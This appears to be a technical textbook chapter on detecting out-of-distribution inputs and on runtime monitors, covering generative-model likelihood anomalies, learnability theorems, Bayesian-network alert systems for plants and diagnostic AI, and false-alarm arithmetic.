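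Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the model Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow transforms each image into random noise by reversible steps, so it can compute the image's probability density exactly. They then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The results are in bits per dimension, a logarithmic score per colour value in which lower means more probable.

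| Model trained on | Images tested | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST, new images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

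Glow, trained on images of animals and vehicles, gave house numbers a higher log-likelihood than new images of animals and vehicles. The gap averaged about 3,300 bits per image, or just over 1 bit for each of the 3,072 values in a colour image. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same ranking, and so did an average over five copies of Glow. A model trained on house numbers did not give animals and vehicles the higher log-likelihood.

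Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the spread of the pixel values. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average colours as the photographs but vary less around them, so they lie in the middle of the model's learned distribution. Making any image greyer raised its likelihood, and images of a single constant colour scored best, at 0.589 bits. The derivation uses an approximation and covers only a simplified Glow, but the greying experiment supports the explanation.

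### Typical sets

One explanation is that the most probable outcome of a long series is often one that never occurs. A hundred tosses of Laskey's weighted coin nearly always give around 90 heads, because there are so many such sequences, although each of them is less probable than a hundred heads. Information theorists call these sequences the typical set. It contains the sequences x whose logarithmic score per toss is close to the score that the model expects, H:

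H − ε ≤ −(1/n) log P(x) ≤ H + ε

For a hundred tosses the expected total is 32.5. A hundred heads scores 10.5, which is 3.3 standard deviations too low.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes flagging inputs outside the model's typical set, whether their scores are too high or too low. The test worked in many cases where plain likelihood had failed, but its success on the same pair of data sets varied drastically from one generative model to another. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), Wang, Dai and colleagues start from the same difference between typical and high-density regions and propose another test. They take its success as a sign that a model can be sound even if a likelihood test based on it fails.

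Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) disagree in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, calling the choice of the typical set arbitrary. Replacing any one typical sequence with the hundred heads gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability, so size and probability give no reason to exclude the hundred heads. They also doubt that images of house numbers would ever appear in an endless supply of animal photographs. If such images never would, their true probability is zero and the high scores are errors of the model.

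Such errors can be tiny overall. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the true distribution gives equal probability to a million states, and a model wrongly moves 1% of the total to 10,000 impossible ones, making each impossible state slightly more probable than each real one. Yet the average log probability of real cases falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255, so the error would barely show in a test on real cases. With 100 impossible states, moving just 0.01% is enough to make each of them more probable than each real state.

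Zhang and colleagues accept that typicality tests often work, but think they do so because they correct for model errors. Whichever side of this dispute is right, it makes sense for someone running a monitor to investigate scores that are too good, as with the laboratory connection that sent only blank records. The patient with the unlisted disease also passes the typicality test, with a score only 1.1 standard deviations above the expected one.

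### Densities and categories

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would remain even if the model were perfect, because a density, unlike a probability, depends on the units and coordinates used to record the data. If the side of a square is equally likely to have any length from 0 to 1 metre, all those lengths have the same density. If we record the same squares by area instead, the density is 1/(2√area), and small squares look the most normal.

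Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible change of coordinates can give every point almost any density. One such change makes all densities equal, so neither a likelihood test nor a typicality test can single out any point. Another leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one. They conclude that every density-based test assumes that a particular representation is the right one.

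A discrete network assigns probabilities rather than densities, and renaming a variable's values doesn't change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their proof doesn't apply directly to this case. But someone had to decide which results count as the same value, and Le Lan and Dinh point out that this choice has a similar effect.

Suppose the laboratory divides "absent" into low normal, middle normal and high normal. The three grades are equally common, with or without D, so they carry no information about D and every posterior stays the same. But each absent finding now divides the probability of a pattern by three. For a patient with three findings, the surprise index rises from 0.047 to 0.20, which is above a 5% threshold. For a patient with all four, it rises from 0.27 to 1, because having all four findings is now the most probable pattern in the network.

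The conflict measure doesn't change, because the extra factors appear in both the numerator and the denominator. Le Lan and Dinh similarly recommend ratios of two densities, which don't depend on the coordinates, and note that someone must still specify how anomalies are distributed. The second density serves as a straw model. Zhang and colleagues list several that researchers have tried on images, including a model trained on deliberately corrupted images, a general-purpose image compressor and a model of images in general. The uniform straw model needs more care, because making it uniform over the new grades changes its ratios by giving normal results a total probability of three-quarters.

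The other lessons apply more directly to discrete networks. PixelCNN, one of the models that gave higher scores to house numbers, predicts each colour value from a fixed list, so the problem occurs with probabilities as well as densities. Zhang and colleagues' million states are also discrete, and the small errors they describe can arise whenever a program learns a network's tables from data. Typical sets matter only when there are many findings. With four, a pattern that is highly probable compared with the others cannot also be one that almost never occurs.

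Computing P(e) exactly doesn't help either. Probabilistic circuits are models made of sums and products, arranged so that exact probabilities can be computed efficiently even with many variables. They remove the error of approximating P(e). But P(e) was already exact in the example of the unlisted disease, and Le Lan and Dinh assume a perfect model in their arguments.

### What the impossibility results prove

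Machine learning researchers call the general task out-of-distribution detection. Two groups have proved that parts of it are impossible, though their theorems are narrower than the word "impossible" suggests.

Zhang and colleagues consider a test that computes a statistic from a single case, using full knowledge of the true distribution P. The test may use any statistic that can take the same value for different cases. They prove that every such test does no better than guessing against some other distributions, because it flags their cases exactly as often as it flags cases from P.

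The proof moves probability between cases with the same value of the statistic. In the four-finding network, the six patterns with exactly two findings have equal probability. If a new source of patients matched the usual one except that everyone with exactly two findings had the first two, the surprise index, the conflict measure and the logarithmic score would all keep exactly the same distributions.

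A check on the first two findings as a pair would easily flag this source in a large batch. But the theorem implies that every statistic, including this one, misses some source, so a user has to decide which failures matter. A check can even do worse than guessing. With a threshold of 2%, the surprise index flags 1.7% of covered patients and none of those with the disease that produces all four findings.

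No test can perfectly separate cases that the model covers and cases from another source if the two can look alike. The four-finding network contains no zero probabilities, so a patient it covers could have any combination of findings. To catch the unlisted disease, a rule must flag everyone with all four findings, including 66% of the patients with D.

Overlap also means that a worse model can be a better detector. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution of images and briefly trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. They then tested how well each model could separate the first model's images from photographs of celebrities. A random image from the first model scored as more normal than a random celebrity photograph 96% of the time under the first model and 98% under the second, even though the second was a poor copy. Success at detecting one chosen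 source is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study whether a program given only labelled examples from the familiar source can learn to classify familiar cases and flag the rest. They call detection learnable if the program's expected loss approaches the lowest that any of its available rules could achieve as the number of examples grows. The same guaranteed rate must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

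Fang and colleagues prove that if every combination is allowed, detection is not learnable, except for trivial sets of rules. This is because the best rule for a region where familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap depends on how common the unfamiliar cases are there, which can't be learned from the examples.

They also prove a negative result for sources that never overlap. The result assumes that the set of rules has limited complexity, that every case can be flagged by at least one rule, and that the rules can accept an unlimited number of different cases. A network with finitely many patterns can't meet the last condition. Fang and colleagues report that with standard neural networks and no overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, in one setting, detection is learnable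 only if the program can choose any rule, except perhaps the one that flags everything.

If there are finitely many patterns and no overlap, the program could flag every pattern it has never seen. This can take a long time, because the program needs about 1,050 patients for a 95% chance of seeing one specific two-finding pattern, and a network with twenty findings has a million patterns. The assumption of no overlap also fails for a disease that mimics D.

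*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the requirement of a single guaranteed rate by letting the number of examples needed depend on the unknown source. Several of the negative results then become positive, but a user who doesn't know the source can't tell when there are enough examples.

### Estimating errors without diagnoses

Steinhardt and Liang show how to estimate a model's error rate on new cases without knowing the correct answer for any of them. Their method assumes only that the inputs fall into at least three groups, which they call views, that are independent of one another given the target. It assumes nothing about how much the new cases differ from the old ones.

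Independent witnesses who agree are probably right. Dawid and Skene used this idea in 1979 to estimate observers' error rates. If three findings depend on one another only through D, we can work out how strongly each is related to D from how they agree.

For findings with identical rates, the calculation fits in a few lines. Let π be the prevalence of D, and let each finding be present in a share a of patients with D and b of the others. Subtract from each finding its average, so that it has a mean of zero. Let c be the average product of two findings and t the average product of three. Independence given D implies

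c = π(1 − π)(a − b)²

t = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)(a − b)³

and therefore

(a − b)² = 4c + (t/c)²

Every quantity on the right-hand side can be measured without any diagnoses. Once a − b is known, t/c gives the prevalence, and the average frequency of the findings then gives a and b.

In the clinic where the prevalence and the tests changed together, c is 0.065 both before and after, so two tests can't reveal the change. If the clinic adds a third test of the same kind, t falls from 0.044 to 0.025. The formula then gives the correct prevalence of 20% and the correct rates of 64.5% and 0.75%. A user can calculate from these that a patient with only one of the first two findings has an 88.5% chance of D, not the 17.4% that the network gives. The simplest sign of the change is the share of patients with all three findings, which falls from 7.3% to 5.4%. Detecting that fall by counting would take about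 700 patients.

Steinhardt and Liang's general method handles targets with k values and findings with different rates. It averages the products of pairs and triples in the same way and solves the resulting equations by tensor decomposition, which breaks a three-way table into simple components. The number of cases it needs grows roughly with the cube of k in practice, but does not depend on how many variables each view contains. The model's loss must be a sum with one term for each view, plus a term that doesn't involve the target. The logarithmic score of the four-finding network's diagnosis has this form:

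−log P(d | e) = log P(e) − log P(d) − Σ log P(finding | d)

(The prior term can go with any one of the views.)

To guarantee three independent views, they built each image in their experiment from three random images of the same handwritten digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 such images and tested it on 10,000 others whose outer pixels they had dimmed by varying amounts. The method estimated the error accurately across the whole range of dimming. This is good evidence that the calculation works when the independence assumption holds, but they built the images to satisfy that assumption, so the experiment can't show how often real data satisfy it.

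The method needs more than independence. If D is very rare, it takes a long time to collect enough patients who have it. If the findings are almost unrelated to D, then a − b is close to zero, and small errors in c and t cause large errors in the estimate. Steinhardt and Liang state that exact estimation is impossible with only two views, but they leave open whether two could provide an upper limit on the error.

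The square root in the formula can also be negative, which gives a prevalence of 90% for a "disease" whose patients rarely have the findings. This is the same population with the names of the two groups swapped. Steinhardt and Liang choose the naming that makes the model look most accurate. That choice is correct as long as the model is still right on the whole, but the method can't detect that the names have been reversed.

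An unlisted disease breaks the independence assumption if it produces the first two findings together, because these are then no longer independent among patients without D. For similar cases, such as different ways of writing the digit 4, Steinhardt and Liang suggest treating the subgroups as separate values of the target, which works as long as the views are independent within each subgroup. With three groups of patients (D, the unlisted disease and neither), each view must have at least three possible results. A single finding has only two, so each of the three views would need a pair of findings. That makes six findings, and the network has four. For the six diseases in CHILD, each view would need at least six possible results.

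The findings also cannot confirm that the assumption holds. Suppose half the patients who would have had D instead have a new disease that produces the findings at the same rates. The findings still fit two groups perfectly. The method returns a prevalence of 10%, with rates of 90% and 5%, and estimates that the network is as accurate as before, even though half the patients in the smaller group do not have D.

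## Monitors in working systems

*On-line Alert Systems for Production Plants* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2006) describes a project with a Danish energy consortium to warn the operators of a coal-fired power station when something was going wrong. Modeling the possible faults proved infeasible because faults were too rare to provide statistics, and the engineers found it hard to say what the faults would be or how they would affect the sensors. Nielsen and Jensen therefore learned a network of normal operation only and looked for readings that did not fit it.

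### An alert system for a power station

The training data were 9,600 sets of 87 simultaneous values from a period when the plant was running at 90% to 100% of capacity. Nielsen and Jensen divided the range of each value into three equal parts, and a program learned a network for one of the plant's four coal mills. At every time step, the system enters all the readings and raises an alarm if their conflict measure is above zero, which means they are less probable together than they would be if independent. The network has no hidden variables, so the joint probability of the readings, P(e), is a product of one entry from each probability table, and the system can repeat the calculation every second.

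The consortium also supplied three test recordings, each with 1,441 sets of readings. Nielsen and Jensen analysed the first two before the engineers told them what had happened. In the first, the pipe that feeds coal into the plant became clogged. The conflict was above zero from reading 1,136 onwards, and the engineers put the start of the problem between readings 1,100 and 1,144. In the second, a temperature sensor was faulty. The conflict values suggested that the fault had begun before the recording did, and the engineers confirmed this.

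The system was less successful at finding the cause. For the clogged pipe, it picked out the sensor that measures the coal's water content. The network had no variable for a clogged pipe, so water content was the closest available explanation. For the faulty sensor, it picked out six variables. The engineers considered four relevant, but the other two were set-points, which are target values rather than measurements.

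The third recording came from a period when the coal was very wet and the plant was hard to regulate. This was unusual but not a fault, and the conflict stayed below zero except at a few isolated readings. Its average was −7.44, compared with −19.96 during normal operation in the first recording, so the level of the conflict gave information that the alarm rule did not use.

The conflict also fluctuated when the plant briefly cut its load from 99% to 84%. The network had learned only from loads of 90% or more, so these readings were out-of-domain although the plant was working properly. An alarm at that point would have correctly indicated that the network did not fit its inputs, but would have been a false alarm if read as a plant fault.

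A second test used simulated data from an oil production facility with 140 sensors. Each of two test runs contained three mild faults, three severe faults and two returns to normal operation. The conflict changed clearly at the severe faults and the returns to normal, but much less at the mild faults. It never rose above zero, because the sensor readings agreed so strongly in normal operation that even a severe fault left the total negative. An alarm at zero would therefore have missed all twelve faults. Nielsen and Jensen conclude that the system should watch for jumps in the conflict, and that the threshold for tracing a fault should be based on values from normal operation.

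To detect jumps, they fit one normal distribution to the most recent conflict values and another to values from some time earlier, then compare how well the two predict the next few values:

Δ = log₂ [ f(next values | recent mean and variance) / f(next values | earlier mean and variance) ]

A large positive Δ signals a change. In the recording with the clogged pipe, Δ rose when the pipe clogged and when the load changed. It also rose around reading 200, where the conflict began to fluctuate after periods with no variation. Nielsen and Jensen could not find out why. The settings, such as how many values to compare, strongly affected the results. Neither distribution comes from the fixed network, so Laskey's bound doesn't limit false alarms.

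Nielsen and Jensen report when the conflict changed but give no detection or false-alarm rates, and two real faults would be too few to estimate those rates. The blind analysis is still good evidence that a network that models only normal operation can reveal faults. It is weaker evidence for the threshold of zero, which worked on the power station but failed on the oil facility.

### Judging another system's output

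A Bayesian network can also monitor another program. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, proposed using knowledge-based systems to do this, and Onnes and colleagues developed the idea for Bayesian networks. Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic program whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The program may be generally accurate but give answers that break the hospital's protocols or do not account for patient information missing from its inputs. Onnes and colleagues propose that experts build a network describing which answers are acceptable. The network contains the program's inputs i, its output o, and context variables that the program does not receive.

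The ordinary conflict measure would also respond to conflict among the inputs. A patient with an odd combination of symptoms could then trigger an alarm even if the program's answer was sensible. Onnes and colleagues therefore subtract that part:

IOconfl(o, i) = conf(o, i₁, …, iₙ) − conf(i₁, …, iₙ) = log [ P(o) / P(o | i) ]

All these probabilities are conditional on the context. The result is positive when the inputs make the output less probable than it was before.

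Onnes, Dastani and Renooij argue in *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks* that zero is not necessarily the right threshold here either. A program that returns the most probable of r possible outputs must itself give that output a probability of at least 1/r. They propose raising an alarm when IOconfl exceeds log(r × P(o)). P(o) cancels from both sides of this condition, so the monitor raises an alarm exactly when the network gives the output a probability below 1/r.

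The two thresholds can give opposite results. For example, a program might have to report whether the patient with two findings in the four-finding network has D.

| Program's answer | Network's probability before and after the findings | IOconfl (base 2) | Alarm at a threshold of zero | Alarm at the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10%, then 28.5% | −1.51 | No | Yes |
| Not D | 90%, then 71.5% | +0.33 | Yes | No |

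With a threshold of zero, the monitor raises an alarm for the answer to which the network assigns the higher probability. The new threshold corrects this, but it is lenient when there are more than two possible outputs. If there are six diseases, a program can name one to which the network assigns a probability of 20% without triggering an alarm, even if the network assigns another disease 70%.

Onnes and colleagues tested the monitors on CHILD, the network for diagnosing "blue" babies. The simulated AI system diagnosed the disease from four reports, and the monitor also received the baby's age and whether it had suffered birth asphyxia. Both used the same probabilities, so any disagreement came from this added context. The 40 combinations of reports and six contexts made 240 cases. The ordinary conflict measure raised an alarm in 28 of them, IOconfl with a threshold of zero in 12, and IOconfl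 with the new threshold in five. Only six cases triggered at least two of the monitors, and one triggered all three.

For one combination of reports, the simulated system diagnosed tetralogy of Fallot. The ordinary measure raised an alarm in all six contexts, while IOconfl with a threshold of zero raised none. With the new threshold, IOconfl raised an alarm only for babies up to three days old with birth asphyxia. The monitor thus responded to context, as intended. But nobody knew which of the 240 answers were wrong, so the experiment can't give detection or false-alarm rates. Onnes and colleagues say that judging the alarms would require a paediatric cardiologist and an assessment of CHILD itself.

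The records from Great Ormond Street suggest why CHILD would need assessing. Among the babies with birth asphyxia, tetralogy of Fallot was much rarer than the expert had estimated, so an alarm about that diagnosis seems reasonable. But persistent foetal circulation was about three times as common as the expert's 20% estimate. If an AI system had learned from such records and correctly diagnosed this condition, CHILD could easily have given the diagnosis a probability below one in six and raised an alarm.

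An alarm from this kind of monitor can therefore mean either that the AI system is wrong or that the patient is outside the network's domain. Suppose an unlisted disease produces all four findings in the four-finding network, and a program correctly answers "not D". The network gives that answer a probability of about 0.01%, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the program wrongly answers "D", the monitor raises no alarm, because the network also wrongly gives D a high probability.

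Onnes and colleagues subtract the conflict among the inputs, but it is worth keeping as a separate check on the network. For the patient with two findings, it gives a reason to doubt the network before doubting the program, but it would give no warning for the patient with all four.

### What safety engineers ask of a monitor

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews monitors for systems such as self-driving cars and medical robots. Developers of these systems often have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues say that the requirements for a detector should be measurable, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, rather than vague, such as "a robust detector". A detector should also work on more than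 one timescale, because conditions can change suddenly, as when a warehouse's lights fail, or over weeks, as when crops grow around a farm robot.

Hodge and colleagues also warn against equating "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". A system may fail in a familiar situation, or handle an unfamiliar one correctly even though its safety case no longer supports it there. They found that some researchers judge safety by a detector's accuracy alone, and they point out that a system that works 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1%.

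*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of monitor on a small neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the limits the engineers designed the system for. The second measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges of each image, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The third rejects a result if the values just before the neural network's output differ from those in correct detections during training.

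Dario and colleagues ran the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. They scored each monitor by three shares of all the images: the safety gain, where the model was wrong and the monitor rejected the result; the residual hazard, where the model was wrong and the monitor accepted the result; and the availability cost, where the model was right but the monitor rejected the result. The model was wrong on 20.2% of images, so the detection rate is the safety gain divided by 20.2%, and the false-alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the remaining 79.8%.

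| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% |
| Inside the model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% |

The three monitors together catch about half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues therefore emphasise that they complement each other. But the monitors also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting images at random at the same rate would catch 41% of the errors. On its own, each of the first two monitors hardly does better than chance. Only the monitor inside the model rejects errors much more often than correct results.

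This comparison is somewhat unfair to the first two, because they are meant to reject images for which nobody has shown that the model works, and the scoring penalizes them for doing so when the model happens to be right. An airline would still lose the model's output in those cases, and Dario and colleagues conclude that current availability is too low for safety-critical use.

The second and third monitors were also tested on images with added blur, fog, noise or brightness. The monitor of image properties caught every error on images with the mildest added noise, but only because it rejected 99.8% of those images. On images with moderate frosted blur, the model was wrong 39% of the time and the same monitor caught only 16% of the errors. The four properties it measures evidently changed too little under that blur.

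A counterpart to the monitor of operating conditions is useful for Bayesian networks because it tests the model's assumptions directly, with information that the model doesn't use. In the example of the man's blood in the pregnancy system, a rule that compares the sample with the patient's registration record would catch the error even if the blood values were so ordinary that no check on the findings could detect it. Such rules only cover assumptions that somebody thought to write down.

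### Rules around a diagnostic network

In *Beyond Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, Kulkarni and Schumann combine a network that diagnoses faults in a drone's electric power train with a separate program that checks conditions over time. They build the network from an engineering analysis of how each component can fail. The program checks, for example, whether the battery voltage has stayed below a limit for two seconds, and passes the result to the network as a finding. A momentary drop therefore doesn't affect the diagnosis, but one that lasts a minute may indicate a battery too weak to use.

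Kulkarni and Schumann note that some warnings are expected just after a system changes its mode of operation, and that a diagnosis should ignore them for a set time. The power station could have used such a rule when its load changed, but a real fault that began during the change would have stayed hidden until the time was up.

The network allows for unknown causes and false sensor alarms by giving each fault a small probability of occurring when none of its listed causes is present. This makes the diagnosis more cautious, but it can hide a poor fit, as a hidden variable for scrambled records can. If unexplained faults become common, the network will keep attributing some of them to this small probability, so somebody has to count them to notice the increase.

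### How often an alarm is right

Suppose one case in 1,000 is out-of-domain, and a check detects 90% of these cases and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows the results for 100,000 cases.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Covered by the network | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,089 alarms, only 90 are correct and the other 999 are false. An alarm raises the probability that a case is out-of-domain from 0.1% to about 8%.

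Improving the detection rate barely increases the share of alarms that are correct. If the check caught all 100 out-of-domain cases, 9% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% while still detecting 90% of these cases would raise that share to 47%.

A small network may be unable to achieve such a low false-alarm rate. The least probable patterns in the four-finding network each have a probability of 0.28%, so a check that flags even one pattern has a false-alarm rate of at least 0.28%. Even if every out-of-domain patient showed that pattern, only 26% of the alarms would be right. A doctor would need more findings to raise that percentage.

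A second check on the flagged cases can reduce false alarms. If it has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first check and its errors are independent of the first's, 81 out-of-domain cases and about 10 covered ones remain flagged, so 89% of the remaining alarms are correct. This improvement depends on the errors being independent. The surprise index and the uniform straw model rank the patterns in the four-finding network identically, so using one to confirm the other would add nothing. A new blood test or a check of the patient's records is more likely to be independent.

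When a machine is monitored continuously, even a low false-alarm rate produces many alarms. At one set of readings per second, a rate of 1% means 864 false alarms a day. Neighbouring readings resemble each other, so many of these alarms would occur in clusters, and the operator might see fewer separate incidents. Nielsen and Jensen reduced the noise in their plots by showing the 90th percentile of the last 30 conflict values, which a single high value can't push above zero.

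### Responses to an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to abstain from answering. In the example with 100,000 cases, this withholds 90 unfounded answers and 999 good ones. Abstaining on every alarm is worthwhile only if an unfounded answer does at least eleven times as much harm as withholding a good one. That may be true of a drug dose but probably isn't of a suggestion that a doctor will check anyway. The calculation also leaves out a drawback of abstaining, which is that somebody still has to decide what to do about the patient.

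Asking a person deals with that problem and can bring in new information, as when MUNIN's builder found the wrong amplitude in his own data. But it is slow. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the 1,089 alarms take about 180 hours, or two hours for each out-of-domain case found. Asking a person therefore suits a hospital better than a landing aircraft, where the person may have only seconds to respond. Along with the alarm, the person needs somewhere to start, such as a list of the conflicting findings and of any hypothesis that would explain them.

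When there is no time to ask, the system can switch to a simpler rule. Hodge and colleagues call this a safe fallback and expect it to perform worse than the main system. In one of their examples, a controller calculates which states a machine could soon reach and hands control to a separate safety controller if any looks unsafe.

A fallback helps only if it doesn't depend on the assumption that has failed. A rule that treats every patient with at least two findings as having D is simpler than the four-finding network, but it would also misdiagnose patients with the unlisted disease. Sending every flagged patient to a specialist would be safer because it doesn't require a diagnosis. False alarms also matter less with a good fallback. If the specialist visit is cheap and harmless, it may be acceptable to send 999 patients unnecessarily in order to reach the 90 who need it.

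Revising the network is the slowest response, and a single alarm rarely justifies it, since most alarms come from cases that the network describes correctly. If the builders added a new disease and estimated its table from the 1,089 flagged patients, 92% of the data would come from patients without that disease. They first need to find out what was wrong with the flagged cases. They should also examine a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm, because a disease that mimics D may never raise one.

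Hodge and colleagues recommend retraining when the data have shifted as a whole, and say the developers must then update the detector, the description of the intended environment and the safety case. For a fixed network, this means recalculating the thresholds, because the surprise index and the false-alarm rates depend on the network's tables. The developers can instead leave the network unchanged and narrow its stated domain. The power station's operators could do this by using the alert system only at loads of 90% or more, the range its training data covered.
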